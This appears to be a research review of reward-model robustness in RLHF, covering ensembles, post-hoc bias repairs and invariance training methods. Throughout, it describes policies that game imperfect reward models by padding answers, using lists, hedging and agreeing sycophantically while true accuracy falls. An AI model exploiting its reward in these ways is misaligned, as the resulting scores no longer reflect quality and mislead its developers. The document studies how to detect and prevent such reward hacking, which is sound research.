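An older way to estimate how wrong a reward model may be is to train several and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. They point out that the average isn't cautious, since one model that badly overrates a response can raise it. Using the lowest score protects the policy as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response.

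*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives all three rules from one formula,

combined score = −β × log( average of e^(−score/β) ),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose three members give a response 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0 points. With a very large β, the combined score is close to the average, 1.73. It is 1.43 when β is 1 and 1.10 when β is 0.1, close to the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), so the penalty for disagreement follows from β and the developer doesn't have to tune it. But if all three members give 3.0 points, the result is 3.0 for any β, whether or not the response deserves it.

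Using synthetic preference labels, Coste and colleagues reported that an ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 five times from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Within a task and size, all 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

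Ensembles of five reward models did help in best-of-N sampling on summaries. The policy's output beat the original policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with five from different pretraining runs. Many ensembles that use less compute, such as those that *UMM-RM* (2025) lists with several output layers on one shared network, lose the variety that comes from separate pretraining runs.

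Ensemble members from different pretraining runs still shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant with reinforcement learning against such an ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so an audit of the labels would have found no preference for lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much text from the source. A policy trained for factual accuracy learned to write short summaries with few numbers.

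In each case, policies trained against individual members drifted in the same direction as the policy trained against the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to a general property of ensembles: members disagree about responses near the boundary between good and bad, but they can all extrapolate the same way far from the training data. Taking the lowest score fails here because it requires at least one member that doesn't overrate the response, and there is none.

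Later experiments gave similar results. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained on school mathematics problems with several language models as evaluators. The combined reward was smoother than the reward from one evaluator, but the share of correct answers improved at first and then fell while the reward kept rising. Because a program can check the answers to these problems, this result doesn't depend on a gold model.

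### Four judges worth one and a half

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of ensemble members' scores can reveal an error that all the members share. Suppose every member gives padding an undeserved point. The scores would be the same if padding deserved the point, and so would the disagreement between members, so measuring disagreement cannot reveal the error.

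They also calculate how much shared error reduces the value of an ensemble. If J members have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

independent members. In an audit of openly available reward models, four members were worth about 1.5. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be somewhat too pessimistic, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error that all the members share.

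Sampling more responses in best-of-N can quickly cancel such a small gain. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bound on how much the ensemble overrates the chosen response grows with √(log N) and shrinks with the square root of the effective number of members. Increasing the effective number of members from 1 to 1.5 lowers the bound by 18%. Increasing the number of sampled responses from 16 to 64 raises it by 22%, which exactly cancels the improvement.

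An ensemble of five reward models picked correct answers to school mathematics problems slightly more often than its individual members did (by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8). For each problem, the models chose among 32 responses from a very small language model. No more elaborate way of combining their scores was clearly better than a plain average. Averaging picked a correct answer on 10% of the problems, although at least one of the 32 responses was correct on 37% of them.

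An outside measure of quality can reveal errors that the ensemble's members share. Afrin and Shihab use this to certify limits on how much the ensemble overrates the response it selects and how much quality is lost compared with the best response available. The tester draws two responses to each prompt and measures their difference in quality in two ways, for example with a program that checks the answer and with a judge outside the ensemble. If the errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the ensemble's errors, they cancel on average, leaving an estimate of the ensemble's own error variance.

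On the mathematics problems, with 80 pairs of responses, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the resulting limits were no tighter than those already implied by the range of the scores. Reducing the allowance to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs.

A guarantee from held-out data has a different weakness. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which measures a reward model's errors on a separate set of examples and sets error margins wide enough to cover a chosen share of them. The margins are valid for new responses of the same kind. A developer would need them most when the policy has moved far from the data used to set them, but the paper acknowledges that they may then become unreliable.

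The certificate from two measures avoids this problem only if the tester collects the pairs from the same distribution the search will use. The certificate also requires two trustworthy measures. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer.

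## Can a feature's influence be removed without retraining?

Developers who can't retrain a reward model can still change the text it reads or correct the score it gives. Some of these repairs make the score exactly invariant to the feature on every possible text, while others only bring an average or a correlation to zero on the data the developer used to fit them.

### Scoring one standard form

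The simplest repair is a program that rewrites each response into a standard form before the reward model scores it. The program might delete bold and heading marks and replace every run of spaces with a single space. Call the program c and the reward model r. If two responses y and y′ have the same standard form, then c(y) = c(y′), and therefore

r(c(y)) = r(c(y′)).

This line is a complete proof of exact invariance. The proof doesn't depend on the reward model's weights or on any test data, so it also holds for whatever a policy writes after optimisation. For example, a program that put every final answer in the same kind of box would have removed the cue that Wu and colleagues exposed by swapping the answer formats in a benchmark.

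The proof covers only the variants that the program turns into the same text. Deleting bullet marks from a list still leaves a column of short fragments, and a reward model that gives lists high scores may respond to those as well. A language model could rewrite lists as prose, but it would rarely turn two versions of an answer into identical text, so the proof would rarely apply.

The program also hides formatting that affects quality. If a user asks for a table, the reward model can no longer reward a response for including one. In Python, indentation determines what code does, so flattening it can make working code and broken code identical, and they then get the same score. A developer can leave code untouched and check requested formats separately, but formatting can then affect the score again in those cases.

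### Averaging over both orders

A judge that compares two responses side by side may favour whichever comes first. Let p(A, B) be the probability that the judge chooses A when it reads A first and B second. The developer runs the judge in both orders and uses

q(A, B) = ½ × [ p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A) ].

Exchanging A and B gives q(B, A) = 1 − q(A, B), so the order no longer affects the result. If the judge chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% when it comes second, A gets the average, 60%, in either order.

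Averaging over both orders doesn't recover information that the order effect has hidden. If a judge always chooses the first response, each response in every pair averages 50%. A milder bias still moves the average toward 50%. Suppose a judge would choose A 62% of the time without any order effect, and that placing A first adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing it while placing it second subtracts 2. The judge then chooses A 92% of the time when it is first and 18% when it is second, for an average of 55%.

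Ordinary reward models score each response separately, so they can't have this bias. The order effect described earlier came from the answer options listed in the prompt. Averaging over every order of four options would remove it exactly but would require 24 evaluations. Averaging over just the four rotations of the list puts each option in each position once, but it guarantees only that rotating the list again won't change the average.

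### Subtracting a feature's contribution

No program can reduce all long and short answers to the same text, so repairs for length usually estimate its contribution to the score and subtract it. In the basic version, as Lamparth and colleagues formalise it,

new score = score − g × φ,

where φ is the measured feature and g is its coefficient in a linear regression of the score on all the listed features. They prove that the new score has a coefficient of zero for that feature on the audit distribution, and that the other coefficients stay the same.

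A score can have a coefficient of zero on a feature and still correlate with it. Suppose the score rises by one point for each standard deviation of length and one point for each standard deviation of list use, and the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Subtracting the length term leaves a score that depends only on list use but still has a correlation of 0.5 with length.

### Removing a direction inside the model

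*One Bias After Another* describes a repair that works on the feature vector h, from which the last layer computes the score. For length, the repair starts with long and short correct solutions to the same mathematics questions. The developer averages h over the long solutions and over the short ones, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction p, called a linear probe. Every new response then gets its score from

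h − (p·h) p

instead of h. The score can no longer change when h moves along p, whatever the text. But adding words to a particular answer also moves h in other directions, which still count. With a linear last layer, what must vanish is the average difference in score between the long and short solutions used to build the probe, because p points along the difference between their averages. For length itself, the repair therefore guarantees only a zero average effect on the fitting data.

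The study tested the repair on the five reward models whose biases it had measured. Each cell gives the value before and after the repair. In the first row, a negative number means higher accuracy on long answers.

| Measurement | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B | Allen Llama 8B | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on short minus long correct answers (points) | 7.5 → 5.5 | 13.9 → 3.1 | 11.8 → 3.0 | 25.0 → 6.4 | −34.2 → −0.8 |
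| Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | 27.1 → 0.8 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 9.4 → −3.6 |
| Accuracy gap between first and last position, school mathematics (points) | 24.3 → 19.1 | 7.5 → 2.5 | 4.4 → 2.4 | 18.2 → 16.2 | 37.2 → 8.7 |
| Correlation of score and length on RewardBench 2 | 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.30 → 0.31 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.37 → 0.44 | 0.61 → 0.07 |

The repair nearly eliminated the hedging penalty on new questions, but the test used the same hedging phrase as the probe. Some evidence suggests the repair also works for other wording. In 257 RewardBench 2 cases where the hedging probe changed which response a model preferred, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred response as more uncertain than the previously preferred one (3.3 against 2.4 on a ten-point scale).

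DeBERTa's gap closed because its accuracy on long answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. Without length as a cue, it did no better than guessing, since a repair can remove an irrelevant feature's influence but can't give the model a valid basis for ranking answers.

The four newer models penalised length on the mathematics solutions, so removing the penalty raised their scores for long responses on all data. On RewardBench 2 (last row), where their scores already rose with length, the correlation between score and length became slightly stronger, and for the Allen model the increase was statistically significant. According to the study, this is the intended effect of correcting a penalty. A developer who used the correlation on RewardBench 2 as the test would conclude that the repair had made the problem worse.

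Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when all the probes were combined. The study reports no meaningful loss, but its tolerance was 5 points, about the distance between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. The repair can also change the scale of the scores. For one Skywork model, the average margin between better and worse responses shrank from 20.2 to 5.0 points when the length, position and hedging probes were combined. If β stays the same, the KL penalty has about four times as much weight relative to the score.

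The repair failed for sycophancy. Its probe separated agreement with the user from disagreement, but agreeing is correct when the user is right. On school mathematics questions that the Allen model would otherwise have got wrong, a correct suggestion from the user led it to the right answer 96.3% of the time before the repair and 27.6% after. The rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

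Stated confidence is another partly informative feature. For Skywork Llama, removing half of each confidence direction left the correlation between the preferred confidence level and correctness at 0.35, while removing all of it cut the correlation to 0.13. For Skywork Qwen 8B, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. How much to remove therefore depends on the model, and finding the right amount requires labelled answers.

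### Erasing everything a linear model could use

Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method of linear removal, in 2023. The aim is to edit h so that no linear function of it is associated with the feature. This holds exactly when the feature has zero covariance with every coordinate of h. For a feature that is either present or absent, this means the average h is the same in both groups.

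Let d be the difference between the two groups' averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of h. For a yes-or-no feature, LEACE replaces h with

h − d × [ dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d ].

The fraction is a linear estimate of how strongly the feature is present, and the edit removes that amount of d. "Closed form" means the formula gives the answer directly, without training. The probe repair also makes the two averages equal on its fitting data. LEACE makes them equal with the smallest average squared change to h, so it should disturb other information less.

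Zero linear association is much weaker than invariance. Suppose that after the edit every unpadded response scores 0, while padded responses score +1 or −1 equally often. Both groups average 0, so the covariance between padding and score is zero. Suppose also that half of a policy's responses are padded, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring of every 16. In 99% of cases, at least one of the 16 will be padded and score +1, so the selected response is almost always padded.

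The averages are also equal only on the data used to compute d, μ and Σ. A policy that pads in a new way can produce vectors whose averages differ again.

### Subtracting the average score at each length

The effect of length on the score can be nonlinear, so *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a curve. For each length, the method estimates the average score of responses of about that length, giving nearby lengths more weight and outliers less, and subtracts this average from each response's score.

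Suppose 500-word responses average 2.0 points and 200-word responses average 1.4. A 500-word response with 2.3 points ranks higher than a 200-word response with 1.9. Calibration subtracts the average for each length, which leaves 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the shorter response now ranks higher.

The method treats the whole curve as bias. It assumes that, averaged over the data, responses of any two lengths are equally good. It also assumes that the data contain enough responses near each length and that the bias changes gradually with length. The first assumption is doubtful for a feature like length, which is partly informative about quality. If the 500-word responses really are 0.6 points better on average, the calibration wrongly removes that difference. Subtracting a linear term has the same weakness.

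Huang and colleagues tested calibration on 33 reward models using RewardBench. The average absolute rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. This drop was almost certain because they fitted the calibration curve to the same 5,970 responses they tested it on. The change in accuracy is better evidence, since the fitting uses no preference labels. Calibration combined with a fixed penalty per character raised the benchmark score by an average of 3.1 points.

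They also used calibrated scores to select the training data for two language models. Compared with uncalibrated scores, this raised win rates against a reference model by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B. The win rate itself adjusts for length.

Correcting scores with a single curve for all prompts can introduce a new bias within each prompt. Imagine a reward model whose scores are unaffected by length. Essay prompts get answers of about 800 words that average 3 points, and factual prompts get answers of about 100 words that average 1 point. Across all the prompts, the score appears to rise by 2 points per 700 words. If this trend is subtracted, an essay that is 200 words longer than another on the same prompt loses nearly 0.6 points relative to it.

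*One Bias After Another* tested calibration on five reward models, using 64 responses to each of 512 prompts. With all responses pooled, calibration cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, which best-of-N sampling chooses between, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork Qwen 8B, the correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14.

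The probe repair reduced the same-prompt figure to 0.04, but the comparison favoured it. The study built new probes for this test from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt, whereas the calibration curve was fitted without accounting for differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average length and score before fitting the curve might close much of the gap.

Removing the correlation also did little to improve quality. When the five models chose among 64 answers to mathematics questions, the probe repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, and none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points. Lamparth and colleagues report that published length corrections can also fail under optimisation in ways that tests on fixed data do not detect.

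### Grouping scores into bins

The repairs described so far only work on a feature that has already been identified. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead remove small differences in score, whatever their cause. Their starting point is that a prompt often has many equally good answers, yet a reward model almost never gives two of them the same score. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 gives −1.3 points to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scores slightly lower than Jack Sock, a wrong answer that gets −18.8.

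They measure two probabilities for a pair of responses a and b:

discriminative ability = P( score of a > score of b + ε, given that a is better ),

specificity = P( | score of a − score of b | ≤ ε, given that a and b are equally good ).

Here ε is a tolerance below which a difference counts as a tie. Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. Most benchmarks contain no pairs of equally good responses, so they do not measure oversensitivity.

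Reinforcement learning can turn tiny differences in reward scores into strong training signals. GRPO, from which Dr.GRPO derives, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If eight equally good answers have scores that differ only in the second decimal place, dividing makes their advantages about as large as those in a group with real differences in quality. If the slightly higher scores go to answers with a feature such as hedging, the policy learns to hedge.

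Viswanathan and colleagues prove that bins can solve this problem under favourable conditions. Suppose quality comes in separate levels, and irrelevant features move the score by less than half the distance between levels. The score then ranks every better response above every worse one, but almost never gives equal responses the same score. A threshold halfway between two levels makes both probabilities equal to 1. Nobody knows the levels in practice, so the method estimates the groups for each set of responses:

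1. Score each response four times while randomly switching off 2% of the network's units (a technique called dropout), and measure how much the score varies.
2. For each pair of responses, use this variation to estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. Form groups in which this probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 80%, for every pair.
4. Rank the groups by average score and replace each response's score with the rank of its group.

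They used 13 handwritten prompts to choose Δ and the probability level for each reward model. The table shows results before and after grouping on the part of RewardBench 2 whose prompts have several correct answers.

| Measurement (%) | Skywork V1 | Skywork V2 | GRM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 42.4 → 52.5 | 45.2 → 50.4 | 41.4 → 78.5 | 35.4 → 56.0 |
| Discriminative ability | 99.2 → 97.4 | 98.1 → 96.0 | 97.0 → 82.6 | 93.3 → 85.4 |
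| Prompts with every correct answer above every wrong one | 99.0 → 74.5 | 88.2 → 67.7 | 83.3 → 35.3 | 68.6 → 36.3 |

Specificity rose for all four models, but both Skywork models still separated about half of the equally good pairs. The last row shows the drawback of grouping more clearly than the pairwise figures do. On at least a fifth of the prompts, grouping tied a wrong answer with a correct one when the original scores had separated them.

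Training results are the better test of whether the exchange is worthwhile. In one experiment, 80% of the preference pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging. Policies trained on the raw scores first improved at the task and then got worse as they filled their answers with words like "possibly". Policies trained on the grouped scores hedged less and kept their performance.

In a more realistic experiment, the policy trained on ordinary prompts with each of the four reward models. Grouping improved the results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and Viswanathan and colleagues count no significant losses. But a loss is hard to establish with three runs per setting. For Skywork V2 with the stronger KL penalty, the average score on competition mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouping because one run collapsed, but this didn't count as a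 loss because the spread between runs was so large. Some of the gains only reduced the harm done by training. With GRM and the weaker penalty, training without grouping lowered the mathematics score from 47.2% to 39.5%, while training with grouping lowered it to 45.9%.

Grouping scores into bins does not limit the effect of an irrelevant edit. Suppose the bins are one point wide, the original scores are spread evenly, and padding adds 0.1 points. One response in ten then crosses a boundary and gains a full point, so the average effect is still 0.1 points. Bins help only if the scores cluster away from the boundaries, which is why the method looks for clusters instead of rounding.

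Grouping can also erase deserved differences, and usually does when they are well below Δ. If a reward model scores one summary slightly higher for a useful detail that another lacks, grouping may turn the two into a tie. When all eight responses to a prompt fall into one group, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. This should happen more often as the policy improves and its answers become more alike. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that grouping may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach. The method doesn't separate deserved differences from undeserved ones, because it uses only their size and how much they vary under dropout. A stable bonus for padding therefore survives if it is well above Δ.

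## Does training for invariance produce it?

Developers who can retrain a reward model can try to prevent a bias instead of correcting it afterwards. They can add training pairs or loss penalties, change the network's structure, or give some pairs less weight. Researchers published several such methods in 2025 and 2026. Some come with proofs, but these don't show that the trained model's score stays the same when only the irrelevant feature changes.

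### Many reward functions fit the same preferences

In the earlier example, where every extra hundred words bring exactly one more useful fact, preferences can't distinguish a reward function that rewards facts from one that rewards length. If a function gives *a* points per fact and *b* points per hundred words, the loss depends only on the sum *a* + *b*. For example, a function that gives 1.5 points per fact and subtracts one point per hundred words has the same loss as one that gives half a point per fact and ignores length.

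Training still ends at one of these functions, and the starting network determines which. Gradient descent changes the weight on a feature in proportion to how strongly that feature varies in the network's internal vector. If length varies ten times as strongly as the number of facts, and both weights start at zero, the weight on length grows ten times as fast. Length then contributes a hundred times as much to every margin as the number of facts does, or 99% of the total.

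Real data contain exceptions, but a few make little difference. If the better answer is also the longer one in 98% of pairs, a model that scores answers only by length is right 98% of the time. It will be about as accurate on a held-out test from the same data, so the test won't reveal the problem.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) takes the word "shortcut" from earlier studies of image classifiers that relied on an image's background or texture because it correlated with the label. Earlier remedies trained classifiers to perform equally well across groups of images with different shortcuts. This requires someone to record the shortcut in each image, and preference datasets rarely contain such records.

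Veitch and colleagues derived two independence conditions for counterfactual invariance, one across all responses and one among responses of equal quality. A penalty based on either condition can be added to the loss. However, a score can satisfy either condition without being invariant, and enforcing the wrong one creates a bias.

For example, suppose quality *q* and length *l* each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. A score equal to *q* does not depend on length but still has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Changing the score to *q* − 0.5 × *l* removes that correlation by taking off half a point for every standard deviation of length. A penalty on the overall correlation therefore favours this biased score over the invariant one.

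### Adding pairs in which the features come apart

New training pairs can supply the evidence that ordinary preferences lack. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this with a method called Crome. They start from about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and proceed as follows:

1. Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness.
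2. It rewrites each preferred answer to be worse on one attribute, and each rejected answer to be better on one attribute. The better version in each new pair gets the label "preferred".
3. Other new pairs combine two existing answers with an unrelated question. These pairs get the label "tie".
4. A filter keeps only those new pairs on which an ordinary reward model's predicted probability misses the label by more than 0.2.

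The final training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original. Pairs with a preferred answer use the ordinary loss. For a tie with margin Δ, the loss is

−½ × [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero and rises to 1.13 when the margin is 2. (The combined formula in the paper has an extra minus sign that would reward large margins, but the text makes the intention clear.)

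Tied pairs with unrelated questions are convenient because they require no rewriting, but they don't test whether a reward model ignores a feature when the answer is relevant. A reward model that gives a point for bullet points only when the answer fits the question has a margin of zero on every such pair, yet it still rewards bullet points in ordinary use. Srivastava and colleagues describe the pairs as teaching the model this same rule, that "bullet points should be rewarded only if the content of the answer is relevant".

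They also tried tied pairs that are closer to the definition of invariance, in which a language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content while keeping the rejected answer's style. The match was imperfect, and the main version of Crome doesn't use these pairs. In the ablation, every kind of tied pair improved on having none. Pairs of answers to unrelated questions gave the best result on RewardBench, but content-matched pairs gave the best result on reWordBench, the collection of surface edits by Wu and colleagues. This is what one would expect if tying answers to unrelated questions does less to produce invariance.

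The table shows results for reward models that are built on Gemma 2 9B and score each answer separately. RRM is an earlier method that adds training examples using answers taken from other questions. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the description.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from UltraFeedback | 74.6 | 74.8 | 74.0 |
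| RewardBench | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| reWordBench | 61.5 | 65.7 | 69.8 |

Crome and ordinary training give nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs, although the resulting models behave differently elsewhere, so such a test can reveal little. When the model scores each answer separately, Crome beats ordinary training by 8.3 points on edited text and 6.3 points on unedited text. The drop caused by the edits therefore shrinks only from 17.7 to 15.7 points. When the model reads both answers side by side, the drop shrinks more, from 21.3 to 15.1 points. These differences are rough because some edits apply to only part of the benchmark. Still, most of the improvement with separate scoring comes from better judgement in general, and the model remains very sensitive to the edits.

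Crome's largest gains are on safety prompts. When Gemma 2 9B wrote several answers to each harmful prompt and the reward model chose one, Crome chose a harmful answer less often than the ordinary model did. However, the rate rose with the number of answers for both, from 32.2% with two answers to 39.4% with 32 for Crome, and from 32.8% to 42.1% for the ordinary model.

### What Crome's theorem assumes

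Srivastava and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that treats learning a reward as sparse regression, the search for a formula with few non-zero coefficients. They assume that:

- every attribute is either +1 or −1;
- the true reward depends on a small number of relevant attributes and products of two such attributes;
- each edit flips exactly one relevant attribute and never changes an irrelevant one.

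An irrelevant attribute such as length then has the same value before and after an edit, so length by itself cancels from the difference in reward. Among all formulas that fit these differences exactly, the regression picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest total size. The theorem limits the error in the coefficients to a constant times

S × ( 4/k + √( 8 log(k + ℓ) / m ) ),

where k is the number of relevant attributes, ℓ the number of irrelevant ones, m the number of edited pairs, and S the total size of all but the largest true coefficients. The attraction of this result is that ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. With five relevant attributes, going from a thousand irrelevant attributes to a million raises the second term by about 40%.

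The cancellation also limits what the theorem can show. Length never varies within the edited pairs, so they contain no evidence against rewarding length. The regression sets the coefficient for length to zero only because it is designed to keep coefficients small. Crome's actual training has no such rule, and it includes the original pairs, in which length may well vary with preference.

The theorem is also uninformative for the number of attributes in the experiments. With k = 5 and the constant from the proof, it permits an error more than four times the total size of the true coefficients, so a formula with every coefficient at zero would satisfy it. The paper calls the guarantees indicative and acknowledges that real edits often change irrelevant attributes along with the relevant one.

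Crome encourages invariance but does not prove it, and it uses a language model to choose which attributes count as relevant. In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a table of two causes of global warming, and the attributes are accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is a reasonable choice because the user asked for a table. To reduce conciseness, the language model added an opening pleasantry and repeated the conclusion. Training on the original answer paired with this padded version penalises padding directly, even though Srivastava and colleagues present Crome as needing no knowledge of spurious features. The quotation marks and typos in reWordBench are a better test of invariance to features outside the training design. Srivastava and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether the benefit extends to entirely new kinds of irrelevant feature.

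In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also strengthen the relevant signal, but without new preference pairs. They train a decoder to recover the question's internal representation from the answer. In theory, the trained reward is the ordinary reward minus a multiple of the decoder's error, so an answer scores higher if the decoder can recover the question from it. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

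To test whether style affects the decoder's error, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini restyle answers while keeping their facts. The error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases, which shows a penalty on restyled text. They interpret this result as a sign that the decoder filters out style, but a signal unaffected by style would favour neither version. An answer that begins by repeating the question might also lower the error and raise the reward without helping the user.

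### Penalising dependence on a list of features

If developers know which features they want to neutralise, they can measure them and add a penalty to the loss. Ye and colleagues' method, PRISM, minimises

−log σ( margin − λ₁ × K ) + λ₂ × R,

where K is the similarity of the two responses on the listed features and R is the sum of the squared correlations between each feature and the score within a training batch. K lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the responses have nearly the same length, tone and so on.

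K does not depend on the score, so subtracting it only changes how much each pair moves the weights. Pairs that match on the listed features move them more, which makes sense because length can't explain why one response was preferred if both are equally long. The effect is slight, though, because Ye and colleagues set λ₁ to at most 0.1, so a perfectly matched pair moves the weights at most 11% more than it would without K.

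The correlation penalty R can have more effect, but it acts on the overall correlation between reward and length. If better answers tend to be longer, removing that correlation makes the reward model penalise length among equally good answers.

The theory behind PRISM treats a change of length or tone as a reversible transformation, like a rotation, and defines a similarity measure that stays the same under all such transformations. The implementation instead uses an ordinary similarity between measured features, which changes whenever the length of one response changes. Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on prediction error for new preference data, but this bound doesn't limit how far any feature can move the score.

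Someone also has to choose the features. A program measures length and the variety of words, and GPT-4o rates tone, sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Most people would count helpfulness as quality, so a penalty that fully removed its correlation with the score would defeat the purpose of the reward model. If the request to GPT-4o fails, a count of certain words replaces its rating. The sycophancy rating then starts at 5, rises by half a point for each word like "absolutely", and falls by half a point for each "however".

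PRISM reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model from the group that assembled the training data. The main experiments don't separate the effect of K from that of R.

On another benchmark, RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary model's scores correlated strongly with length. RM-Bench also allows a more direct test, because it presents right and wrong answers in several styles. In the Easy comparisons, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the wrong answer does. A model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on both, but PRISM was right on 90.6% of Easy comparisons and 46.9% of Hard ones. Eight of the twelve other reward models in the paper's comparison had a smaller gap.

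PRISM can therefore have near-zero correlations with three listed features and still respond strongly to style. One possible reason is that formatting, which differs between the styles, isn't on the list. Another is that effects in opposite directions can cancel in a correlation. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance and suggest detecting them automatically as future work.

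The workshop paper *GUARD* proposes a stricter penalty, on the mutual information between the score and a sensitive category. Mutual information is zero only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in every category, so it stays above zero when opposite shifts in the average cancel out and leave the correlation at zero. *GUARD* reports nearly neutral results on two datasets of stereotypes and extends the method to 19 categories of harm.

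Equal distributions still don't imply invariance, as the coin example from Fawkes and Evans showed. They can also be undesirable, because if answers in one harm category really are worse than those in another, an accurate score depends on the category. *GUARD* enforces the condition with an adversary, a second network trained to predict the category from the score. If the adversary failed, that would show only that this particular network couldn't detect a dependence, which is weaker than the abstract's claim of verifiable independence.

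### Splitting the internal representation

CausalRM needs no list of features. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, Yang and colleagues take the feature vector h, from which an ordinary reward model computes its score, and map it to two vectors. The "causal" vector is meant to hold what determines quality, and the "non-causal" vector everything else. The loss has four parts:

- A linear layer computes the score from the causal vector alone, with the ordinary preference loss.
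- An adversary tries to predict the preferred response from the non-causal vector, and training changes that vector to make the adversary fail.
- A decoder reconstructs h from both vectors, so that together they keep the original information.
- A penalty limits how much information each vector carries.

By construction, the score can't change when only the non-causal vector changes. But this is invariance to an internal vector. Padding an answer changes h, and the causal vector may change with it.

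Whether training produces invariance to length depends on which vector ends up encoding length, and the objective seems to push it into the wrong one. If longer answers usually win in the training data, length helps predict preferences, so the adversarial part drives it out of the non-causal vector. The reconstruction part keeps it from disappearing altogether, so it ends up in the causal vector, where it can influence the score. Only the information limit counters this, and it applies to accuracy as much as to length. The objective therefore filters out features that don't predict the training labels, but a shortcut like length does predict them.

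The experiments are more favourable than this argument suggests. In one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred responses and 20% of the rejected ones in a dialogue dataset, then trained reward models on it. In the test data, the phrase appeared before 30% of both kinds. If it appeared independently in the two responses, 42% of pairs had exactly one response with the phrase, and a model that always chose that response in those pairs would lose about 9 points of accuracy.

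The ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points compared with training on clean data, and CausalRM lost 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that has an information limit but doesn't split the representation, lost 4.0. The information limit may therefore provide most of the protection, and the split another 2.3 points.

In a second test, Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The standard deviation between groups was only 0.03 for CausalRM, while the other models mostly gave lower scores to longer solutions. This comparison is weaker evidence because solutions of different lengths may differ in quality, and the standard deviation depends on the scale of each model's scores.

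CausalRM was also more accurate than the alternatives on new data, by 2.6 points in mathematics and 1.6 in dialogue. Policies trained against it solved 74.0% of problems on two mathematics benchmarks, compared with 66.9% before reinforcement learning and 67.8% with the ordinary reward model. Policies trained against InfoRM solved only 48.0%. InfoRM had resisted the added phrase in dialogue much better than the ordinary model, so robustness to one planted cue is weak evidence of how a reward model will perform in another use.

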